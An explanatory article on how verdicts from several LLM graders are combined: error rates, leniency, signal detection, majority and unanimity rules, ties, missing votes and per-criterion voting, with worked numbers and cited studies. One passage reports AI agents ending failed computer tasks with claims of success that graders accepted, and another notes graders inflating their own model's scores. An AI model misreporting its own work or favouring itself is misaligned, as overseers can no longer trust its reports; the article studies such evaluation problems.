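# Aggregating verdicts from multiple LLM graders and how grader leniency shapes outcomes

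## What is an LLM grader, and what makes one lenient?

An LLM grader is a large language model (LLM) that judges whether a piece of work, usually the output of another language model, is good enough. The term also covers the model's prompt and settings, since changing either can change the judgement. Researchers also call LLM graders judges, raters or validators, and call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The practice spread because human labelling is slow and text matching is fast but crude. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimated the work of labelling the feedback that five models wrote on 366 faulty student programs at about 200 person-hours. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave 400 quiz questions to nine models. People accepted 56.5% of one chat model's answers, while a program that required an exact match with a reference answer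 accepted 0.25%.

In the quiz experiment, the grader receives a question, a list of reference answers and the response under test, and must reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". One question asks for the five Tudor monarchs, excluding Lady Jane Grey. A response that lists James I in place of Henry VIII is clearly wrong. The response "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" is harder to judge because it names the right people but doesn't specify which Edward or which Mary. The human annotators' rules treated such under-specified answers as incorrect, but the graders' standard prompt did not spell out that rule. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best graders in the study, marked only 33.9% of the under-specified answers incorrect, compared with 98.3% of those that named a wrong person or thing.

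A verdict is a grader's pass or fail on one item, and a score is a number on a scale. Evaluators often combine verdicts on the same item from several graders, called a panel. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI products read Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. It splits each reference answer into single claims and uses three models from different companies to judge whether the response states each claim. A claim counts if at least two verdicts are yes. The paper cites earlier evidence that a varied panel outperforms one large grader and reduces the effect of each model's own bias. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found another practical reason to use a panel, which is that no model they tested was consistently the best grader. Combining three models' ratings of sentiment and toxicity cut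 the average deviation from human scores by more than a third.

### Verdicts against reference labels

To call a verdict wrong, an evaluator needs a trusted answer to hold it against. This reference label comes from human experts or from an objective check, such as running the code that a model wrote. The base rate is the true share of acceptable items in the set. Suppose a set holds 1,000 items, 600 of them acceptable, so that the base rate is 60%. The verdicts of a grader, B, might fall out like this:

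| | Acceptable items | Unacceptable items |
|---|---|---|
| B passes | 540 | 80 |
| B fails | 60 | 320 |

The true-pass rate is the share of acceptable items that the grader passes, here 540 of 600, or 0.90. It is also called the sensitivity or true positive rate. The false-pass rate is the share of unacceptable items that the grader passes, here 80 of 400, or 0.20. Papers often report its complement, the specificity or true negative rate, which is 0.80 here. The true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate is the grader's discrimination, also known as Youden's J, which is 0.70 here. A perfect grader has a discrimination of 1, while a grader that passes everything, or passes items at random with any fixed probability, has a discrimination of 0.

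Two more graders judge the same items. Grader A is lenient and passes nearly all the good work and half the bad. Grader C is strict.

| Grader | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Discrimination | Pass rate | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lenient) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 62% | 86% |
| C (strict) | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 44% | 80% |

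The pass rate is the share of all items that a grader passes, rightly or wrongly. A passes 588 acceptable items and 200 unacceptable ones, so its pass rate is 78.8%. Its accuracy is also 78.8%, but this is a coincidence that occurs because its false-pass rate is exactly one half, so it fails as many unacceptable items (200) as it passes.

The accuracy figures in the last column depend on the base rate. If 900 of the 1,000 items were acceptable, A would be right on 93.2% of them, B on 89% and C on 72.5%, so the lenient grader would rank first even though its error rates hadn't changed. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for choosing graders by J, which depends only on the two error rates. In one of the paper's cases, rule violations made up 8.3% of the labelled responses. One grader caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses,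 while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second grader has the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because most of the responses were harmless, but the first has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. J weighs the two error rates equally, so it is better suited to comparing models than to settings where one kind of error does far more harm.

### A lower bar, or unnoticed faults

People call a grader lenient for two reasons. It may tell good work from bad as well as a stricter grader but set a lower bar for passing, or it may miss flaws.

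Signal detection theory offers a simple way to separate the two. It assumes that the grader gives every item an inner score and passes items that score above a cutoff. Acceptable items tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. Suppose the scores of unacceptable items form a bell curve around 0 and those of acceptable items form one around 2.1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A cutoff at 0 then passes 50% of the unacceptable items and 98% of the acceptable ones, which are grader A's rates. Raising the cutoff to 0.84 gives B's rates of 20% and 90%, and raising it to 1.64 gives 5% and 68%, which are very nearly C's. Under these assumptions, A, B and C could be one model with three cutoffs.

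A grader that moves its cutoff to let more good work through also lets more bad work through. The distance between the two centres, which the theory calls d′ ("d-prime"), stays at 2.1 wherever the cutoff is, but discrimination as measured by J changes. J is highest when the cutoff is midway between the centres and shrinks as the cutoff moves toward either end, so A's low J of 0.48 need not mean that A is worse at recognising bad work.

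Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found that earlier work in the context can make a grader more lenient without anyone asking it to be. Three open models checked mathematical solutions, sometimes after an exchange in which the model had checked a different solution and been asked to repair it. After such an exchange, the models wrongly failed fewer correct solutions in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with a filler exchange of similar length. The study also tested a matched set of faulty solutions. Compared with no earlier exchange, Ministral-3-14B's true-pass rate rose from about 31% to 37%, and its false-pass rate rose from 3.1% to 4.3%. The shift in cutoff survived statistical correction in 13 of the 15 combinations. A change in d′, which measures how well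 a model separates correct from faulty solutions, survived in none, though the test for d′ was only half as sensitive and could have missed a small gain.

Leniency of this sort can improve a grader. Mazaheri and Mazaheri read 50 of Ministral's wrongful fails by hand and found that 41 were plain mistakes rather than defensible strictness. Moving grader C to B's cutoff would likewise raise its share of correct verdicts from 80% to 86%.

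People can also deliberately make a grader stricter or more lenient by changing the wording of its rubric. In the stress test *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), switching from a strict safety rubric to a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model. Over 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", and verdicts on ambiguous items changed more often than those on clear ones. The Tudor answers also fit this kind of leniency, since a grader that rejects nearly every wrong name but accepts "Edward" for Edward VI is probably applying a looser standard of correctness.

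Leniency is harder to correct when a grader doesn't notice faults. Suppose a grader overlooks the fault in half of the unacceptable items, so that those items score just like sound ones. If it passes nearly everything in which it finds no fault, it has a true-pass rate of 0.98 and a false-pass rate of 0.49, almost the same as grader A's. But raising its cutoff does little good. To lower its false-pass rate to grader B's 0.20, it would have to fail six in ten of the items in which it found no fault, and its true-pass rate would drop to 0.40, compared with B's 0.90. Telling the two kinds of leniency apart therefore requires a second pair of rates, from the same grader under a stricter prompt or cutoff.

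Jain and colleagues describe what looks like leniency of the second kind. They had 14 models judge feedback on student programs. Most of the graders passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This was hard to see from their accuracy, which was high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader that passed exactly 96% of the valid feedback and 75% of the invalid feedback would be right on 91% of such items, while one that passed everything would be right on 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but passed the least valid feedback, 83.8%. In the bell-curve picture, both pairs of rates imply a d′ of about 1.1, half that of A, B and C. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore seems to have applied a stricter standard without being better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

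Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points each. The lapse appears in its marking of one answer, which explains how a refrigerator moves heat but never mentions an expansion valve. The grader ticked the valve point anyway and got the other nine right. Over the whole set, it accepted 10.4% of the absent points and rejected 0.1% of those present. The two kinds of leniency are not fully distinct in the refrigerator example, since the answer does mention that the refrigerant expands, and a generous reader might take the valve as implied.

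### Pass rates and other measures of leniency

A high pass rate may only mean that the work was good. The pass rate mixes the grader's error rates with the base rate:

pass rate = base rate × true-pass rate + (1 − base rate) × false-pass rate

The strict grader C passes 66.8% of items in a set where 95% are acceptable, while the lenient grader A passes 64.4% in a set where only 30% are acceptable. Anyone who saw only the two pass rates would think C was the more lenient grader.

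Even a lenient grader can report too low a figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that every imperfect grader overstates the share of acceptable items when that share is low and understates it when it is high. The grader reports the correct share when that share equals the false-pass rate divided by the sum of the false-pass and false-fail rates. This share is 96% for grader A, 67% for B and 14% for C. A lenient grader is, in effect, one that overstates quality on almost any set of items.

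Thakur and colleagues derive the same number from a different model, in which a grader follows the criteria with some probability and otherwise tosses a biased coin. The probability of following the criteria equals J, and the coin's chance of landing on "pass", which they call the leniency bias, equals Lee and colleagues' crossing point. For GPT-4 Turbo, they estimated a J of 0.87 and a leniency bias of 0.69. Most of the graders they tried had a leniency bias above one half, so those graders tended to pass answers when they weren't following the criteria.

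Other authors use simpler measures, and the choice of measure can change which grader looks lenient. The most direct is the false-pass rate. It does not depend on the base rate, provided the faults are of a similar kind, but it should be read alongside the true-pass rate, because a grader that fails everything has a perfect false-pass rate of 0. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a grader's errors that are false passes. By that measure, A scores 94%, B 57% and C 10% on the set with 600 acceptable items, which matches intuition. On a set with 900 acceptable items, however, B's score falls to 18%, so it seems strict rather than slightly lenient, even though the grader has not changed. Because the score depends on the set as well as the grader, comparisons across sets can mislead.

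Where graders give scores, the usual measure is the mean offset, the average difference between the grader's scores and the reference scores. Zhu found that Claude Haiku 4.5's scores on the ten-point checklists were 0.46 points too high on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean offset. The same happens with the equivalent measure for verdicts, the pass rate minus the base rate. For B, this is only 2 percentage points because its 80 false passes nearly offset its 60 wrongful fails. Vaugrante and Hagendorff therefore also report the average size of the errors, regardless of sign.

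### The calibration set

All these measures except the raw pass rate require reference labels. Evaluators measure a grader's error rates by running it on a calibration set, which is a collection of items with reference labels. Collot and colleagues call this a golden set. The acceptable items give the true-pass rate and the unacceptable ones give the false-pass rate, so even a large set reveals little about leniency if it has hardly any unacceptable items. Collot and colleagues point out that evaluators who also use labelled items to choose a cutoff need a separate batch for that, or the grader will look better than it is.

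"Calibration" has another common meaning in machine learning, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A model is well calibrated in that sense if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The standard measure is the Expected Calibration Error. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) objects that this measure conflates a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with its general tendency toward confidence or caution. A grader that returns only pass or fail gives no probabilities, so calibrating it means measuring its true-pass and false-pass rates against reference labels.

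## How do voting rules turn several verdicts into one?

The simplest voting rules are k-of-n rules, which pass an item when at least k of the n graders pass it. Unanimity sets k to n, so a single fail rejects the item. The any-one-passes rule sets k to 1, and a majority rule requires more than half of the graders, such as two of three or three of five.

Any item that passes with a high k also passes with a lower one. Raising k therefore never raises the panel's true-pass or false-pass rate, however good or bad the graders are. The same is true of raising a single grader's cutoff.

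### The three graders under each rule

Suppose graders A, B and C form a panel, with true-pass rates of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70 and false-pass rates of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that once we know whether an item is acceptable, one grader's verdict gives no information about the others'. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models provided only about as much information as two independent votes, so a real panel will probably gain less from voting than this one.

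All three graders pass an acceptable item with probability 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.617. Exactly two can pass it in three ways: A and B without C (0.2646), A and C without B (0.0686), or B and C without A (0.0126). These add up to 0.346. The same sums for the other cases give this table:

| Number of passes | Acceptable items | Unacceptable items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.7% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 12.0% |
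| 1 | 3.6% | 49.5% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 38.0% |

Each rule adds up the rows from the top until it reaches its threshold. On the set of 1,000 items, 600 of them acceptable, the results are:

| Rule | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Discrimination | Pass rate | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity (3 of 3) | 0.617 | 0.005 | 0.612 | 37.2% | 76.8% |
| Majority (2 of 3) | 0.963 | 0.125 | 0.838 | 62.8% | 92.8% |
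| Any one passes (1 of 3) | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.379 | 84.8% | 75.2% |

The same verdicts can thus produce a pass rate of 37% or 85%, depending on the rule. The unanimous panel is stricter than its strictest member, C, which passes 44% of the items. The any-one-passes panel is more lenient than its most lenient member, A, which passes 78.8%. Majority voting is the most accurate rule here, and it beats the best single grader, B, which is right on 86% of the items. Its pass rate is also close to the true 60%, partly because its 22 wrongful fails cancel out 22 of its 50 false passes.

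Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested unanimity with real graders. Six open models wrote 492 database queries, and the same six models judged them. To get reference labels, Ullah and Serwadda ran each query on ten databases and compared the results with those of a human-written query. They tried every panel of one to six graders. The best single graders had a discrimination of just under 0.4, and some graders that passed nearly all the correct queries also passed more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best unanimous pairs and triples did slightly better. Panels of four or five had a low false-pass rate, but their true-pass rate fell too, because "every extra judge is another chance to veto". Ullah and Serwadda chose unanimity because a wrong query can silently corrupt later work, while a wrongly rejected one only goes to a human reviewer.

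### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1.

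If three graders are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority is therefore right with probability 3p² − 2p³. If each grader is right 80% of the time, the majority vote of three graders is right 89.6% of the time, and that of five is right 94.2% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half. If three graders are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right 35.2% of the time.

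The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a version of the theorem in which each judge in a court must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. For a grader, this means a true-pass rate above one half and a false-pass rate below one half, so being right more than half the time overall is not enough. Grader A is right on 78.8% of the items but doesn't meet the second condition. A majority vote of three independent graders with A's error rates would pass 99.9% of the acceptable items but also half of the unacceptable ones.

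Many real graders, including most of those that judged feedback on student programs, are further from meeting this condition. Three independent graders that each catch 25% of the bad items would catch only 15.6% of them by majority vote. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of all 14 graders caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while the strictest grader alone caught 53.5%.

The theorem also assumes that voters are equally good. If a grader that is right 95% of the time joins two that are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 81.6% of the time, even if their errors are independent. Giving each grader an equal vote is then less accurate than using the best grader alone.

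### One model many times, or several models

An evaluator can also get several votes by running one model several times on the same item. The verdicts may differ because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Ullah and Serwadda turned this randomness off, so a second run would mostly repeat the first. With the randomness on, a vote over repeated runs corrects occasional mistakes, but not ones the model makes on most runs.

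*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows both effects. The study ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, nine times on checklist items for coding tasks. On 80.2% of the items, the model was right in most of its runs, and a majority of seven runs was right on 99.6% of these. On the other 19.8%, a single run was right 10.5% of the time, and accuracy fell to 6.5% with a majority of three, 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero is true by definition, since the same nine runs were used to sort the items into the two groups, but the earlier decline is what Condorcet's formula predicts when p is below one half. More votes push overall accuracy toward 80.2%, the share of items on which the model is usually right. If a few votes have already corrected most of the errors on those items, further votes can lower overall accuracy.

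The main reason to build a panel from several models is that one model may be right where another is consistently wrong. Much of the later work on such panels builds on *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). At the time, most evaluators used one large model, usually GPT-4. Verga and colleagues replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

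They averaged scores from 1 to 5, and used what they called "max voting" for quiz answers, which were either correct or incorrect. Taken literally, the maximum of three pass/fail verdicts is the any-one-passes rule, but a remark elsewhere in the paper about panels without a clear majority suggests that they meant the most common verdict. In the running example, the any-one-passes rule gives a pass rate of 84.8%, while taking the most common verdict gives 62.8%.

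The quiz verdicts were compared with human judgements using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Quiz dataset | GPT-4 | Best single panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

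The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but voting itself seems to explain little of its lead. On the first two, every panel member beat GPT-4 on its own, and the panel was at most 0.014 ahead of its best member. On two sets of harder questions that required several searches, the best member was slightly ahead of the panel. But the best member wasn't always the same model, and an evaluator without human labels wouldn't know which to pick.

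The panel's ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.917 with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The correlation was 0.817 for GPT-4's ranking and 0.883 for those of the best single members. On one set of questions, each grader inflated its own score more than the other graders did, and pooling the verdicts reduced this bias. At the prices of the time, the three models together cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

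GPT-4's poor performance also depended on the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink the comparison, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt reduced GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.509 and the panel's to 0.699, below GPT-4's. With its own best prompt, the panel still had a higher kappa than GPT-4.

### Means and medians of scores

Verga and colleagues averaged the 1-to-5 scores because three graders often gave three different numbers, which left no majority. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, list averaging scores as a common method, along with majority voting and averaging the probabilities that graders assign to each answer.

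The mean uses the size of every score, so one extreme grader can move it. If three graders give 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3, while the median, the middle score, is 4. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that a single faulty grader can bias the mean without limit, for example by flattering every answer or giving every answer the same score. A fixed scale limits the shift, but with three graders scoring from 1 to 5, one grader can still move the mean by up to 1.33 points. *RoPoLL* recommends replacing the mean with an estimate that is less sensitive to outliers. The median is the simplest of these.

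If the evaluator then applies a cutoff, the median of an odd panel gives the same result as a majority vote, because the median is above the cutoff exactly when more than half of the scores are. The mean can give a different result. With scores of 5, 3 and 3 and a cutoff of 3.5, the item passes on the mean, which is 3.67, but fails on the median and by majority vote.

Small details can make a voting rule stricter. In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025), one of the voting rules gives an item the top score of 5 if more than half of the graders score it above a threshold, and a 1 otherwise. A grader whose score equals the threshold therefore counts against the item, and the item fails if the panel splits evenly.

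### Ties, refusals and unreadable outputs

Pass/fail votes can tie only when the number of votes is even. A tie-breaking rule is then a choice of k, the number of passes required. In a panel of four, k is three if ties fail and two if ties pass. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes the resulting asymmetry as a matter of arithmetic, but its effect can be large. If a fourth grader with C's error rates joined A, B and C, again with independent errors, the panel would pass 52.0% of the items if ties fail and 65.3% if they pass.

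The same choice arises with an odd panel when one grader returns no verdict. Suppose grader C stops responding and the evaluator still requires two passes out of three. If the missing vote counts as a fail, both A and B must pass an item, and the panel's pass rate is 56.9%. If it counts as a pass, a pass from either A or B is enough, and the pass rate is 83.9%. With all three graders working, it was 62.8%. Taking a majority of the two remaining votes requires the same choice, because a tie must count as either a pass or a fail.

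Missing votes are common enough to affect results. In Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of the graders' outputs had no usable label, often because a field in the structured reply was missing or didn't match the feedback under review. Their majority rule required eight "valid" votes out of 14, so a missing vote had the same effect as an "invalid" one. The resulting estimates of each model's share of valid feedback were off by up to 14.8 percentage points. The researchers then repaired many of the outputs, for instance by treating "incorrect" as "invalid" and by matching feedback whose wording differed slightly. This reduced the missing share to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points.

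A rule that instead rejected feedback after four "invalid" votes was almost unaffected by the missing votes. This rule in effect counts a missing vote as a pass, which did little harm in a set where more than nine in ten items were valid. In a set of mostly bad work, counting missing votes as passes would do more harm than counting them as failures.

A unanimity rule is especially sensitive to counting missing votes as fails. If each of 14 graders independently lost 9.7% of its verdicts, about 76% of the items would lack at least one verdict, and the panel would reject all of those items, whatever their quality.

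An evaluator can avoid choosing a default by leaving out the affected items, but those items may not be typical. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had models judge fixes for 250 software issues, and the first 15 failed requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash involved only nine of those issues. Li retried failed requests and asked once more when a reply was unreadable. If the second reply was also unreadable, Li counted it as a rejection. This default applied to only one of more than 26,000 responses, so it hardly affected the results.

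*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether graders change their verdicts when a prompt is reworded, treats refusals and unreadable outputs separately. It never assigns an unreadable output to the nearest label. It leaves refusals out because, if they counted as a third kind of verdict, a grader that refused every item would appear perfectly consistent. But leaving them out means each grader is tested on a different set of items, so the benchmark also compares graders on only the items they all judged and reports a harsher figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

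A grader may also reply that it can't decide or that the evidence conflicts. Unlike a refusal, this is a judgement about the item, and a majority can outvote it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 cases in which a panel of three fact-checking graders gave a definite answer although the evidence conflicted. In 14 cases, all three graders had made the same mistake. In the other 13, two graders outvoted one that had declined to pick a side. With three possible answers, even a panel with an odd number of graders can tie, for example when three graders each give a different answer.

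### Voting on each criterion or on the whole

Many rubrics have several criteria, so an evaluator must also decide what the graders vote on. They can vote on each criterion separately, after which a rule combines the results, or each grader can reach an overall verdict and the panel can vote on those. The two orders can disagree. Suppose an answer must be both accurate and complete to pass:

| Grader | Accurate? | Complete? | Overall verdict |
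|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| B | Yes | No | Fail |
| C | No | Yes | Fail |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Fail |

Suppose one of three graders finds an answer both accurate and complete, another finds it only accurate, and the third finds it only complete. If the panel votes on each criterion, the answer passes both by two votes to one, so it passes overall. If the panel votes on the overall verdicts, the answer fails by two votes to one. When an item must meet every criterion, voting by criterion is never stricter than voting on overall verdicts, because any two graders who pass the item overall must also have passed it on each criterion. The two methods always agree if a pass requires a unanimous vote.

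The difference between voting on overall verdicts and voting on each criterion grows with the number of criteria. Suppose an answer covers all ten points on a checklist, and three independent graders each recognise any given point 90% of the time. A single grader ticks all ten points 35% of the time, so a majority vote on overall verdicts passes the answer 28% of the time. If the graders vote on each point instead, the majority ticks any given point 97.2% of the time and all ten points 75% of the time. Suppose instead that the answer lacks one of the points, and that each grader ticks the missing point by mistake 20% of the time. The answer then passes 1.7% of the time with a vote on overall verdicts and 8% of the time with a vote on each point. In this example, voting on each point raises the pass rate much more for the complete answer than for the incomplete one, because a single grader's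 failure to recognise a point can be outvoted before it fails the whole answer.

In the benchmark for office documents, graders vote this way on each claim. Tang and colleagues collected both kinds of vote by having five models compare pairs of dialogues on ten qualities, such as accuracy and safety, and also give an overall preference that didn't have to follow from those ten judgments.

In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) criticises Verga and colleagues' panel for combining everything into one score with no breakdown by criterion. Dussert's own system checks whether a model's outputs comply with rules, such as those on data protection and accessibility. It adds up weighted scores for the criteria but also sets a minimum for each, and it stops using a model that falls below any minimum, however high its total.

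## How much do LLM graders differ in strictness, and why?

LLM graders' pass rates differ by a few percentage points when they check short answers against a key, but their average marks can differ by a fifth of the scale when they mark essays. The best-supported causes are the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. Strictness can also change between versions of a model, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one study. It is less certain that ambiguous items widen the differences, and even less certain that graders are more lenient toward models from their own company.

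### Checking answers against a key

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured strictness on a task that leaves little room for opinion. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on many subjects. Ten models then judged whether each response was correct, given the right answer. The researchers tested each model with three prompts, from a bare instruction to a long list of rules, steps and examples, and at two levels of reasoning effort, for 60 combinations in total.

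Every combination agreed with the labels on between 92.7% and 98.3% of the items, but the share of errors that were false passes varied with the prompt and the model. It was 81.3% with the bare prompt and 52.4% with the long one. Among the models, it ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On the 124 items where at least 90% of the combinations agreed but not all did, it ranged from 0% for three of the models to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Reasoning effort made little difference to the share, which was 69.2% at the default setting and 66.9% at the low one.

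These shares make the graders look further apart than they are, because accurate graders make few errors. The counts behind them are small:

| | Verdicts | False passes | False fails | Share of errors that are false passes | Pass rate minus base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt, all models | 12,000 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% | +2.1 points |
| Long prompt, all models | 12,000 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% | +0.2 points |
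| Gemini 3.7 Flash, all prompts | 3,600 | 208 | 6 | 97.2% | +5.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, all prompts | 3,600 | 65 | 93 | 41.1% | −0.8 points |

The long prompt lowered the share of false passes by 29 percentage points but the pass rate by 1.9 points. The 56-point gap between Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra corresponds to a 6.4-point gap in their pass rates.

The share of errors that are false passes is also noisy when a grader makes few errors. At the default effort, gpt-oss-120b made 36 errors across the three prompts, and 14 of them (39%) were false passes. Even if those errors were independent, the 95% margin on that share would be about 16 points either way. On the 124 near-agreement items, GPT-5.5's share was 0%, but it made only five errors. GPT-5.6 Terra's 0% is more reliable because it made 57 errors on those items, all false fails.

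The labels are another weak point. For 553 of the 600 items, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the verdict on which at least 90% of the combinations agreed, and they labeled the other 47 by hand. A mistake shared by all the graders would therefore count as correct, and a lone dissenter would count as wrong even if it was right. This may explain part of the prompt's effect. The long prompt told graders to fail an answer whose reasoning contained a critical error, even if the final result looked plausible. A grader that followed this rule could fail an answer with the right result, and its verdict would be counted as a false fail. The long prompt produced 150 more false fails than the bare one, 125 of them on the items labeled by near-agreement.

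Other tests of pass/fail graders also find more false passes than false fails, though not for every model. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as graders, false passes made up roughly 60–65% of the three best graders' errors. In *OSReward* (2026), where models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer, false passes outnumbered false fails by three to one, or about two to one among the strongest graders. Every grader's most common error was to accept an unfinished task. The graders relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they often passed failed runs that ended with a claim of success because they overlooked the failure, rather than because they had lower standards.

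In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged harmless responses, while another grader did the opposite. Comparing false passes with false fails can't show which study had the most lenient graders, because the result depends on the share of responses that were actually bad.

### Marking essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays. Each model marked each essay three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, which guards against picking the most striking comparison afterwards.

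The Brazilian essays earn up to 200 points for each of five skills, or 1,000 in total. Llama 3.3 70B's marks averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below. The other ten models fell in between, all below the human marks. The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays and publish little about their markers, so we can't be sure that a model that matched the human average would be marking correctly. But the 219-point gap between the most lenient and the strictest model doesn't depend on the human marks, because all the models marked the same essays.

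Two trained people marked each English essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale. The models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set. A range across 11 markers will usually exceed the gap between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' was 8 to 15 times as large as the one implied by the two people's marks. Randomness in the models' output explains little of this spread. Turning it off changed each model's average mark on a sample of the Brazilian essays by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

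A single average can hide that a grader is lenient with some essays and strict with others. On the Brazilian essays, the models marked the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Sunkavalli calls this scale compression because the marks bunch toward the middle.

Marks can look compressed even when they aren't, because of regression to the mean. The essays with the highest human marks include some that got a generous marker, so a second marker, human or model, will tend to give them lower marks. To allow for this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's marks and compared the models' marks with the other person's. Compression remained in two of the four essay sets, vanished in one and reversed in the fourth. Adding a constant to every mark can't correct real compression, because the marks of weak essays have to go down and those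 of strong essays have to go up.

### Why correlation misses an offset

Despite the 219-point spread, each model's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.47 to 0.56. Anyone choosing a grader by correlation would have thought the 12 models nearly interchangeable.

The usual (Pearson) correlation between human marks x and a grader's marks y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If a grader takes 100 points off every essay, its average also falls by 100, so every difference y − ȳ stays the same and so does r. Multiplying every mark by the same positive number doesn't change r either, because the number cancels.

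Suppose three essays have human marks of 400, 600 and 800. One grader gives 430, 630 and 830, and another gives 210, 410 and 610. A third compresses the scale and gives 500, 600 and 700. All three graders' marks have a correlation of 1 with the human marks.

For this reason, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement instead. Its denominator includes the differences between the graders' averages, so an offset lowers the correlation. In the example, it is 0.99 for the grader that scores 30 points too high and 0.69 for the one that scores 190 points too low. The mean offset is still needed to show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient.

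### Differences between models

Models given the same items and the same prompt still differ in strictness, which is the strongest evidence that strictness depends on the model. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's answer-checking task, switching models changed the share of grading errors that were false passes by 23.2 percentage points on average, compared with 18.1 for switching prompts and 2.3 for switching reasoning effort.

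Results from their other task, rating sentences for sentiment and toxicity, support the same conclusion. Averaging three models' ratings cut the bias, meaning the distance between the average rating and the human average, by more than a third when the graders' prompts and scales could also differ. With the same prompt and scale, the reduction was 27.9% for sentiment and 18.6% for toxicity. Varying only the scale cut the bias for toxicity by 25.2%, but by only 4.6% once they excluded one problematic scale that ran from −3 to 3. Adding a second grader helped most, and graders beyond the third added little.

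Averaging reduces bias only when some graders mark too high and others too low. All 11 models gave Sunkavalli's English essays lower marks than humans did, so an average of any three would still have been too strict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested averaging only on ratings, so their results don't show how much a vote would help with pass/fail verdicts.

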